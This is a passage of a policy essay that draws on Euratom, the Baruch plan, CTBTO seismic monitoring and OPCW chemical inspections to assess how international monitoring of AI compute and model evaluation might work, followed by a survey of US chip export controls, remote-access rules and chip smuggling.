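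Article 84 exempts material from safeguards if it is being processed for defence or sits in a military establishment. In 2005 the Court of Justice ruled more broadly that the treaty as a whole does not apply to military uses. The Commission had sued Britain for withholding information about radioactive waste from a small naval training reactor in Greenwich.

This exception probably explains why France could join. France volunteers only selected facilities to the IAEA, yet Euratom has a right to inspect all its civil nuclear material. So a nuclear power has accepted compulsory inspection by an outside body, as long as its weapons were exempt. The United States and China would presumably want a similar exception for AI, but it would be harder to define. Uranium for a warhead has to go to a military site at some point, while the same cluster of chips or the same model can serve an army and a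 bank on the same day.

Under Article 86, Euratom owns the "special fissile materials" (plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233) in its members' civil industry. This ownership has little practical effect, because Article 87 gives whoever lawfully holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it. Power companies therefore buy and burn fuel much as they would if they owned it.

### Lingen and Sellafield

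The Commission has rarely used the heavier sanctions. In 1990 ANF, a reactor fuel manufacturer at Lingen in north-western Germany, sent some enriched uranium to the United States by mistake. That August the Commission put the company under administration for four months. ANF challenged the decision, and the Court of Justice dismissed its case in January 1993. The Commission could therefore enforce a heavy sanction, but this was an easy test because the company had been careless, nobody suspected it of making a bomb, and the German government had no reason to protect it.

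Sellafield, in north-west England, was more difficult. Euratom had every legal right to see the spent fuel in an old storage pond known as B30, and nobody had refused it access. But for years inspectors could not properly check the fuel, because the radiation was too strong and the water too cloudy. In March 2004 the Commission ordered the British government to produce a plan for dealing with the problem. An AI inspectorate could face a similar difficulty if it had a right to a data centre's logs but the operator had never kept usable ones.

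### Working alongside the IAEA

When the IAEA began inspecting under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Euratom's members argued that they already had inspectors. The Soviet Union objected that this amounted to Western Europe inspecting itself. Under a 1973 compromise, operators report to the Commission, the Commission reports to the IAEA, and the IAEA checks Euratom's findings, partly by taking its own measurements. In 1992 the two bodies agreed to duplicate less work. They now share instruments and inspect together, but each draws its own conclusions.

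Euratom (2025) described its present arrangement with the IAEA to the agency's General Conference. The two inspectorates carry out joint inspections, and they planned safeguards together for Finland's underground spent-fuel repository while it was still being designed. Euratom's own laboratory inside the French reprocessing plant at La Hague has measured samples for 25 years. Euratom monitors about 700 installations and 1,500 small holders of nuclear material. It has more than 130 inspectors and made 1,167 inspections in 2016, when Britain was still a member.

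The Soviet objection would also apply to AI. Euratom has more power than the IAEA over a German plant, but Moscow gives its findings less weight because it belongs to the states it inspects. If the EU alone inspected European data centres, even very thorough inspections might not reassure China.

### What Britain had to build

Britain left Euratom on 31 January 2020, and Euratom's rules stopped applying there at the end of that year. The government was leaving the EU and treated the two memberships as legally tied together. It had no particular complaint about Euratom's inspectors.

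Britain then had to replace what Euratom had done. Parliament passed new safeguards laws, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which already oversaw nuclear safety, took on the inspections and the accounts of nuclear material. Britain also needed new agreements with the IAEA, and others with the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and Euratom to keep nuclear trade going. Euratom's title to British-held fissile material lapsed without anybody having to move the material, which suggests that the ownership had meant little.

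The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes a working system. The office made 20 inspections, found no need for formal action in 18, and asked for improvements in the other two. It sent the IAEA more than a thousand reports containing about 500,000 lines of data, but was still helping the agency understand why the reports differ from the records kept on site.

A competent state can evidently do this job itself, but Britain lost outside scrutiny of most of its civil nuclear plants when it left Euratom. Euratom's inspectors had a right to visit every civil plant in the country, whereas the IAEA's 31 inspections there in 2025 covered only four facilities on two sites.

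### Where Euratom's strength comes from

Euratom and the IAEA do much the same technical work, often with the same cameras and seals and sometimes in the same room, so the task can't explain why Euratom is so much stronger. Euratom has no police of its own, but when an operator refuses to let inspectors in, it can call on a court whose orders the national police will carry out. A member that defied the court over an inspection would also put at risk a legal order that protects its trade, its farmers and its citizens abroad.

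I don't think courts explain everything, however. Euratom recruits its own inspectors, and its members have handed over the whole field of safeguards instead of lending it staff for each visit. That is close to what Mitrany wanted, and he later counted Euratom as a proper functional body, unlike the Common Market. Euratom's powers have also grown somewhat, as Haas expected. In 2002 the Court of Justice found that it could also legislate on the safety of nuclear plants, which several governments had considered their own business. But that extension still came from a court, and Britain's departure shows the risk of depending on a general union, since Euratom lost one of its two nuclear-weapon states over a quarrel that had almost nothing to do with nuclear material.

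For compute monitoring, a right of entry like the one in Article 81 would be valuable only in countries that had joined such a union, and most of the chips are elsewhere. For model evaluation, a court could order a company to hand over a model wherever its servers were, if the company had an office or customers in the court's jurisdiction. The EU's powers over AI models depend on much the same leverage.

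### The authority that would have owned the plants

Eleven years before Euratom, the American government considered a body that would actually own nuclear material. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led a committee on the international control of atomic energy. Most of the committee's ideas came from a panel of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Mitrany admired. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential member.

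The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, argued that inspection alone would fail. Plants that make fuel and plants that make bomb material look alike for most of the process, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers as inspectors, and an agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind the people it was checking.

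The advisers therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. States could keep safer activities, such as medical research. Breaches would be much easier to detect, because any national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one state seized the plants on its territory, it would still need time to make bombs, and the others would have a clear warning and plants on their own territory. The plan relied on the hope that technicians could "denature" nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons, but this proved too optimistic for plutonium.

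President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Under the scheme he put forward on 14 June 1946, an international authority would first take control of nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would then stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, with control to follow. He also refused to give up the veto.

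Each side wanted the other to go first. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would disarm with no means of checking what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement. A better negotiator might not have saved it, since Stalin had in August 1945 ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the United States tested one at Bikini Atoll two weeks after Baruch's speech.

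### An international monopoly for AI

The idea has returned in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), which describes four ways the military use of advanced AI might be governed. States could stop the technology spreading and agree norms for its use, as with nuclear weapons. They could supervise AI development closely in every country. They could give a single international organisation a monopoly on the most advanced work. Or one country or company could get so far ahead that it dominated the rest.

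Emery-Xu and colleagues take a monopoly seriously partly because they see close supervision as weak. They find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and great powers have never accepted inspections as invasive as those the IAEA carries out elsewhere. Supervision is also difficult where AI overlaps with cyber weapons, because a cyber weapon, unlike a shell, loses most of its value once others know about it. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but could weaken national sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not recommend it, and conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

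Monitoring would take less work, for the reason given in 1946. If only one organisation may train frontier models, any large training run elsewhere is itself a breach, so inspectors do not have to judge whether it is safe or well tested. But the reduction in work may be smaller than it was for uranium, because somebody would still have to check what ordinary commercial data centres were doing. The organisation could avoid this by owning every large data centre, but that would mean taking over a good part of the world's cloud computing, whereas in 1946 there was hardly any civilian nuclear industry to take over.

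I think seizure is a more serious objection. The organisation's computers would have to be in some country. Lilienthal's advisers could count on a delay between the seizure of a plant and the first bomb, but a host state that seized the building, or a thief who copied the file, could start using a model almost at once. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Spreading the work over several countries made the nuclear plan safer, but here it would give thieves more places to try.

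The problem of who goes first would also return. The leading country would have to give up its lead before it knew that the organisation worked, and the others would have to stop trying to catch up. As training methods improved, the organisation would have to cover more and more activity to keep its monopoly.

A monopoly would change model evaluation even more than compute monitoring. Testers would no longer have to bargain with companies for access, and developers would have less reason to rush a model out ahead of a rival. But the organisation would be testing its own models. It would have no competitor to expose a weak test, and no regulator except the governments that had set it up.

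## Test-ban monitoring and chemical weapons inspections

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna monitors remotely for nuclear explosions, using a worldwide network of instruments. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends inspectors into private chemical plants. Compute monitoring would probably need both methods, because a large data centre is easy to find from outside, but it is hard to tell from there what its chips are doing.

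### How the CTBTO finds an explosion

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996. It outlaws all nuclear explosions and provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the stations met the required technical standard at the end of that year. There are four kinds:

- Seismic stations (170 when the network is complete) record vibrations in the ground, mainly to detect underground tests.
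- Hydroacoustic stations (11) pick up sound in the oceans, either with underwater microphones or with seismometers on islands. Sound travels so far in seawater that 11 are enough.
- Infrasound stations (60) measure pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- Radionuclide stations (80) draw air through filters and look for radioactive dust. Half of them should also measure radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out of an underground cavity when dust stays trapped.

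The stations send their data to Vienna almost immediately, where software looks for groups of signals that a single event could explain. Four things are unknown at the start, namely the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. For each station,

arrival time = time of the event + travel time to the station

and seismologists know the travel times well from past earthquakes. The software moves the assumed event around until the squared differences between the predicted and recorded arrivals add up to as little as possible. At 8 kilometres a second, a typical speed for the fastest waves just below the Earth's crust, a station 800 km further away records the event about 100 seconds later.

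Human analysts then correct the result and issue a bulletin of events. In 2025 a working group of member states agreed that the analysts should start from the output of NET-VISA, a machine-learning program that works with probabilities and takes account of stations that recorded nothing when they should have.

Most of the events are earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. Explosions therefore usually produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with an equally strong first pulse. But a seismometer cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from an equally large chemical one. Only radioactive dust or gas can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The CTBTO passes its data and bulletins to governments, which decide for themselves whether somebody has tested a weapon.

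### North Korea's six tests

The network has detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea has declared, as CTBTO reports. Its magnitudes are slightly lower than those of some national agencies:

| Date | Seismic magnitude |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 |

Magnitude gives a rough idea of the size of the bomb. Seismologists fitted this formula to Soviet tests in Kazakhstan:

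magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The estimated yield is about 0.3 kilotons for North Korea's 2006 test and about 160 kilotons for its 2017 test, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. The true yields could easily be twice as high, because the rock and the depth of the explosion both matter.

It was harder to prove that the explosions were nuclear. Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada measured xenon that wind models traced to North Korea. No station found any xenon after the 2009 test. In April 2013, 55 days after the third test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two radioactive forms of xenon. One has a half-life of about five days and the other about twelve, so their ratio showed that the gas was about as old as the test.

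North Korea has not signed the treaty and hosts no monitoring station. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors the month before its second test, but seismometers in other countries still detected it.

### A network without a treaty in force

The test-ban treaty enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports 187 signatories and 178 ratifications in total.

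The network is running even though the treaty has not taken effect, because the signatories set up a preparatory commission to have it ready for that day, and the only way to do that is to build and operate it. Members also get benefits unrelated to nuclear testing. By the end of 2025, 22 states had agreements to use the data for tsunami warnings. Taking part is also politically easy for governments, since reports of tremors don't oblige anyone to act. China, Russia and the United States all host stations.

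Host states still have some control. Only 50 of the 89 host states have signed an agreement with the CTBTO about the facilities on their territory, and 42 of these agreements are in force. In August 2019, an accident with a missile engine near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, released radioactivity. Two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data two days later, and two more stopped soon after. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary.

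The network also has trouble identifying very small explosions. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, replied that the network had recorded nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. It had detected two tiny tremors twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak to establish their cause from those records alone.

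An on-site inspection might settle such a question, but no state can request one until the treaty is in force. A state could then ask for a search of up to 1,000 square kilometres, which would need the approval of 30 of the executive council's 51 members. Meanwhile, the CTBTO trains inspectors and rehearses inspections. Sri Lanka was due to host the next full exercise but pulled out in February 2025, and Namibia agreed to take it on in 2026.

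### Inside chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states and bans the use of *any* toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) applied this rule in March 2026, after five European governments announced that their tests had found epibatidine, a frog toxin, in samples from the body of Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. It explained that epibatidine used as a poison would count as a chemical weapon whether it came from a frog or a laboratory.

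The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which mainly determine what firms must declare and how closely inspectors look. The ban itself is not limited to these lists, so it also covers a newly invented poison. AI rules could work the same way, with a computing threshold to select which runs to inspect and a general prohibition that still applies below it.

| Category | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
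|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, which has almost no use except as a weapon | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and also of mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a gas from the First World War that industry uses to make plastics | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Large producers of organic chemicals on none of the lists | 130 |

The "other" plants make more than 200 tonnes a year of such chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The programme includes them because some could switch to making weapons fairly quickly. They resemble ordinary commercial data centres in this respect.

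Firms report to a national authority, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. In Britain, a 1996 law requires companies and universities to supply the information and admit the inspectors, and the authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The inspectors give one to five days' notice, depending on the category, and check that the plant does what the firm declared and is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals.

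The 200 inspections in 2025 covered plants in 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from finishing the 2026 programme. More than 4,000 of the "other" plants are open to inspection, so at 130 inspections a year each would be inspected about once every thirty years. That is enough to keep governments reasonably honest in their declarations, but it would do little to deter one determined to cheat.

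### Managed access and the inspection nobody requests

Chemical firms feared that inspectors would steal their trade secrets, and governments worried about military secrets. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any place at any time, but it backed away from this in 1991 after considering what foreign inspectors might see at its own secret sites.

The compromise is "managed access". The inspected state may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to pick a random sample of buildings instead of seeing them all, and it may limit chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. The OPCW's portable analysers have a setting for this, which shows only matches with a library of relevant chemicals. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means about whatever it has hidden.

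The convention spells out these rules for the "challenge inspection", its strongest tool. Any member may demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The executive council can stop it only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. (The American law that implements the convention nevertheless allows the president to refuse on grounds of national security.)

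No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). On 5 March 2026 the governments that raised Navalny's death (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom) submitted a request for clarification, a milder step under the same article of the convention. Russia replied eight days later, and OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) shows that the governments were still exchanging letters in May.

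Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued for such an inspection after an attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. But a government that demands a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and invites a demand in return. States have preferred to ask the OPCW for special missions, often to their own territory. Even if an AI treaty included the same right to demand an inspection, the United States and China might both be unwilling to use it first.

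### The dismissal of José Bustani

Members re-elected José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the OPCW's first director-general, without opposition in 2000. Two years later the United States, which paid more than a fifth of the budget, wanted him removed. It accused him of bad management and of acting without consulting members. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, because OPCW inspections there would have weakened the case for war.

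A motion of no confidence in the director-general failed in the executive council in March 2002. The United States then called for a special conference of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. In July 2003 the tribunal that hears employment disputes for many international organisations ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

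This shows how vulnerable the head of a technical body is if a large contributor can assemble a majority against him, though it doesn't prove that Bustani was right about the motive. Haas's conditions for such a body to grow included a strong executive head and a budget that didn't depend on the members' goodwill, and the OPCW had trouble with both in 2002.

### Naming the attackers in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The OPCW oversaw the destruction of the stocks that Syria declared, but chemical attacks continued. The OPCW's fact-finding teams could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. A joint team with the United Nations could name the attackers, and it blamed the Syrian government several times. Russia vetoed the renewal of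 the joint team's mandate in the Security Council in November 2017.

No state has a veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify the attackers in Syria. The team it set up to do this reported in April 2020 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

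The executive council then gave Syria ninety days to declare what it had hidden. Syria did not comply, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that 87 members voted in favour, 15 (including Russia, China and Iran) voted against, and 34 abstained. It was the first time the OPCW had imposed such a sanction on a member, according to Newsday.

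Two of the OPCW's own inspectors also disputed its 2019 report on Douma, which had found reasonable grounds to believe that someone used chlorine. Russia took up their case. The OPCW stood by the report, and its attribution team later blamed the Syrian air force for that attack as well. When Russia invited Bustani to address the Security Council about Douma in October 2020, other members blocked him. Russia's complaint has since become more general. In TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*, Russia's envoy accuses Western countries of taking the OPCW "hostage".

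The OPCW had been saying since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete, and later inspections supported this. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors visit undeclared sites, where they found dozens of bombs, rockets and other munitions (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). The council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, although 19 of the 26 questions about its declaration remained unresolved.

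A host government can lose evidence even when it is cooperating with inspectors. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 gas cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. They had asked the authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but found them gone. Officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them.

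The Syrian case is better evidence for the functionalists than anything in the IAEA's record on Iran. The OPCW, a technical body, gained the power to name attackers because its task required it. It used that power to reach a judgement that Russia and China opposed, and a majority of governments acted on the result. But losing a vote in The Hague did not make Assad open his sites. In March 2026 the director-general told members that the mandate to name attackers covers only Syria, and that he has no authority to act on his own initiative over allegations from Sudan.

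### What a data centre reveals from outside

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, repeat a common description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". How detectable it is depends heavily on size. The treaty proposals they review would regulate training runs from as little as 10^21 operations, and a single chip of the kind described earlier, working at 40 per cent of its peak speed, performs about that many in a month. With 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, a 30-day run at different thresholds would look roughly like this:

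| Operations | Chips | Electricity | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1 | 1.5 kW | Nothing |
| 10^23 | 100 | 150 kW | Nothing unusual |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1.5 MW | An ordinary server hall |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 15 MW | A substation and a large cooling plant |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 150 MW | A major construction site with a new power supply |

Remote monitoring could therefore support the European and Californian thresholds much better than the lower ones some treaty advocates want. A developer could also make a training run less visible by using fewer chips for longer or by dividing the run among several sites.

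Evidence of the largest sites appears early, because construction takes many months and satellites can photograph the foundations, transformers, gas turbines and cooling equipment. Heat-sensing satellites can help show whether the plant is running. Planning applications and grid contracts give the intended size, and suppliers' accounts and customs records show roughly who is buying chips. Analysts can combine these sources to estimate a site's computing capacity, though the estimate is weaker if the buyer used shell companies or the building also houses other equipment.

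A site's electricity demand may even hint at how its chips are being used. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then pause together to exchange results, so demand can swing sharply within seconds. When the chips are serving customers, demand tends to rise and fall with the time of day. But an operator can smooth out the swings with batteries or dummy calculations, and the detailed meter readings belong to a power company in the host state.

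A nuclear explosion sends waves through the rock whether or not the government responsible cooperates with monitors, and it may leak a gas that identifies it as nuclear. A training run sends out only heat, which is the same whether the chips are predicting the weather or training a model to design viruses. An outside monitor can find a site and estimate its capacity, but somebody needs access to the building or its records to learn exactly which chips it contains, whether they are training a model or serving one, whose model it is and what data went into it. Devices and software that report a chip's location would help count chips but would not show what they were calculating.

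### Inspecting without copying the model

Some managed-access practices would transfer easily to AI compute monitoring. Inspectors could spot-check chip serial numbers while the operator kept the screens dark and logged off unrelated systems. It is harder to let inspectors see what the chips have been doing without giving away trade secrets.

One answer is for the developer to save a copy of the model at regular intervals during training, keep the copies, and give the inspectors a fingerprint of each one as it is saved. A fingerprint is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing the file changes the number, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the number.

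The inspectors later choose some stretches of the run at random. For each stretch, the developer loads the saved copy from its beginning onto a computer that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection, then repeats the training. If the result matches the saved copy from the end of the stretch, and both copies match their fingerprints, the record is probably genuine. Only a yes or no result leaves the room, much as with the OPCW's analysers. Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar scheme in 2023.

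Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer has faked 50 of them. Repeating 59 stretches chosen at random, about 6 per cent of the run, would catch at least one fake about 95 per cent of the time. Chips round numbers slightly differently each time, so the two sides would have to agree on how closely the results must match. More seriously, the method tests only the runs that a developer has declared. To detect an undeclared run, the inspectors would also need to know how many chips there are and account for most of the chips' working time.

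The protection also has to be stricter than in a chemical plant, because someone who copies the weights has the whole model, while a visitor who glimpses a reactor vessel learns only a little about the process. Inspectors would have to leave their own devices outside, and the operator would probably want to keep or destroy any storage the inspectors had used.

Model evaluation can use some of the same precautions, since a tester can test a model on the developer's premises without handling the weights. The OPCW's laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests before they may analyse samples, and an evaluation body could examine its testers similarly by giving them a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability. But while a good laboratory can determine whether a sample contains sarin, Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI testing institute as saying that evaluations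 cannot yet certify a system as safe.

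## AI chips and data centres today: monitoring by states

No international organisation tracks AI chips. At the end of 2026, the closest thing to compute monitoring is the American system of export controls, which governs who outside the United States may buy advanced chips and, since November, who may rent them. Its main purpose has always been to keep computing power from China, not to watch for dangerous training runs, but it offers the best evidence so far of what one state can find out about chips in another.

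### Three states with a claim on one data centre

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, ask three questions about a country's control of AI computing: how much of it is on the country's territory, what nationality the data centres' owners are, and what nationality the chip suppliers are. They studied nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, linked data centres. Only 132 of these regions had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the hardware for training models.

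The state that hosts the chips, the operator's home state and the chip designer's home state are often different. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, and rented space for them in a Malaysian data centre. American and Singaporean investigators suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, but Megaspeed denies this.

American operators are common abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects, but these represented 48 per cent of all investment and 56 per cent of investment in projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies ran projects representing 5 per cent of all investment. The figures are rough, because the data end in 2024, information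 on China is limited, and projects representing 36 per cent of investment had no identifiable operator.

Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. The Epoch AI figure mentioned earlier, about three-quarters, covers only AI clusters. If American companies run 48 per cent of the rest, the United States has a legal claim on about 76 per cent of the total, either as host or as the operator's home state. It also has a claim as the home state of Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI chips.

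Each of these claims gives a government different powers. The host state can send officials into the data centre. The operator's home state can order the company to hand over records or drop a customer, although the host state's laws may forbid the company to obey. The chip designer's home state can stop further deliveries and require the designer to build reporting functions into the chips.

### How American export controls work

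The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It rates chips by "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations a second × length of the numbers in bits

A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, and the main threshold for control is 4,800. Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

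Most of these chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss them. The "foreign direct product rule" closes this gap by extending American controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains. The rule also covers goods that a foreign factory makes with American equipment or software. A chip that has never been in the United States can therefore need an American licence to travel from Taiwan to China.

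The United States is applying its own law to events abroad, which the permissive half of the *Lotus* judgment allows. It has no power to seize a chip in Taipei, and the rule works mainly because TSMC needs American machines and customers.

Licences often set conditions on who will use the chips and where. To verify them, BIS officers make "end-use checks", visiting the buyer before the sale or after delivery. The United States cannot lawfully make these visits without the host government's consent, and in China commerce ministry officials arrange and attend them. In October 2022, after long delays in China, BIS announced that it would put a company on a list of unverified buyers if the company's government prevented a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS could add the company to the Entity List, which cuts a company off from most controlled American goods. That December, BIS took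 about two dozen Chinese companies off the unverified list because the threat had led China to let it complete the checks.

BIS has few people to do this work. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and only one covered Southeast Asia, through which many smugglers send chips.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could often rent them in a third country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A rule that took effect on 19 November changed this. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the BIS announcement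 (2026).

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or other restricted countries. That is about 750 chips with a score of 16,000 each. These chips would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, so the American limit happens to be just below the European threshold for a training run.

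The rule counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the limit by splitting chips between them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule also applies if an operator takes on such customers after the chips have arrived. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

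The most inventive part requires the supplier to ask the foreign data centre how it checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not answer, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre in Johor thus has to open its customer records to its supplier if it wants more chips, and American officials do not have to visit Malaysia.

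The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. Two data centres in the same Malaysian industrial park can therefore face different rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

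The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill that would have given it authority over remote access, and WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it lacked that authority. A court might agree that it does. The rule also removed a licence requirement, which BIS had never enforced, for exporting the weights of advanced models. The United States has therefore tightened its control of compute while dropping a specific control on models.

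### What is known about smuggling

Estimates of smuggling differ widely, partly because they measure different things. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through Southeast Asian routes. The buyers used shell companies, research projects and intermediate countries. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, but nobody has shown publicly how much of that hardware reached China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company has "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

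American politicians cite larger figures. Senator Mike Rounds's office claims that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 chips, which could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in three months. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China. The charges are unproven, but if the alleged amount is even roughly right, this one scheme moved more than a hundred times what C4ADS could trace on those regional routes.

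Rounds's bill, which has passed the Senate but not the House, would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. It would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Following up such reports would be a sensible use of BIS's small staff, since a warehouse worker may know what an officer visiting once a year would miss.

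### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tracking

Export controls mostly concern the moment of sale. The Chip Security Act would add a duty to keep track of chips after they leave the United States. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to put the act in the annual defence bill, and that he was the last leader whose consent was needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

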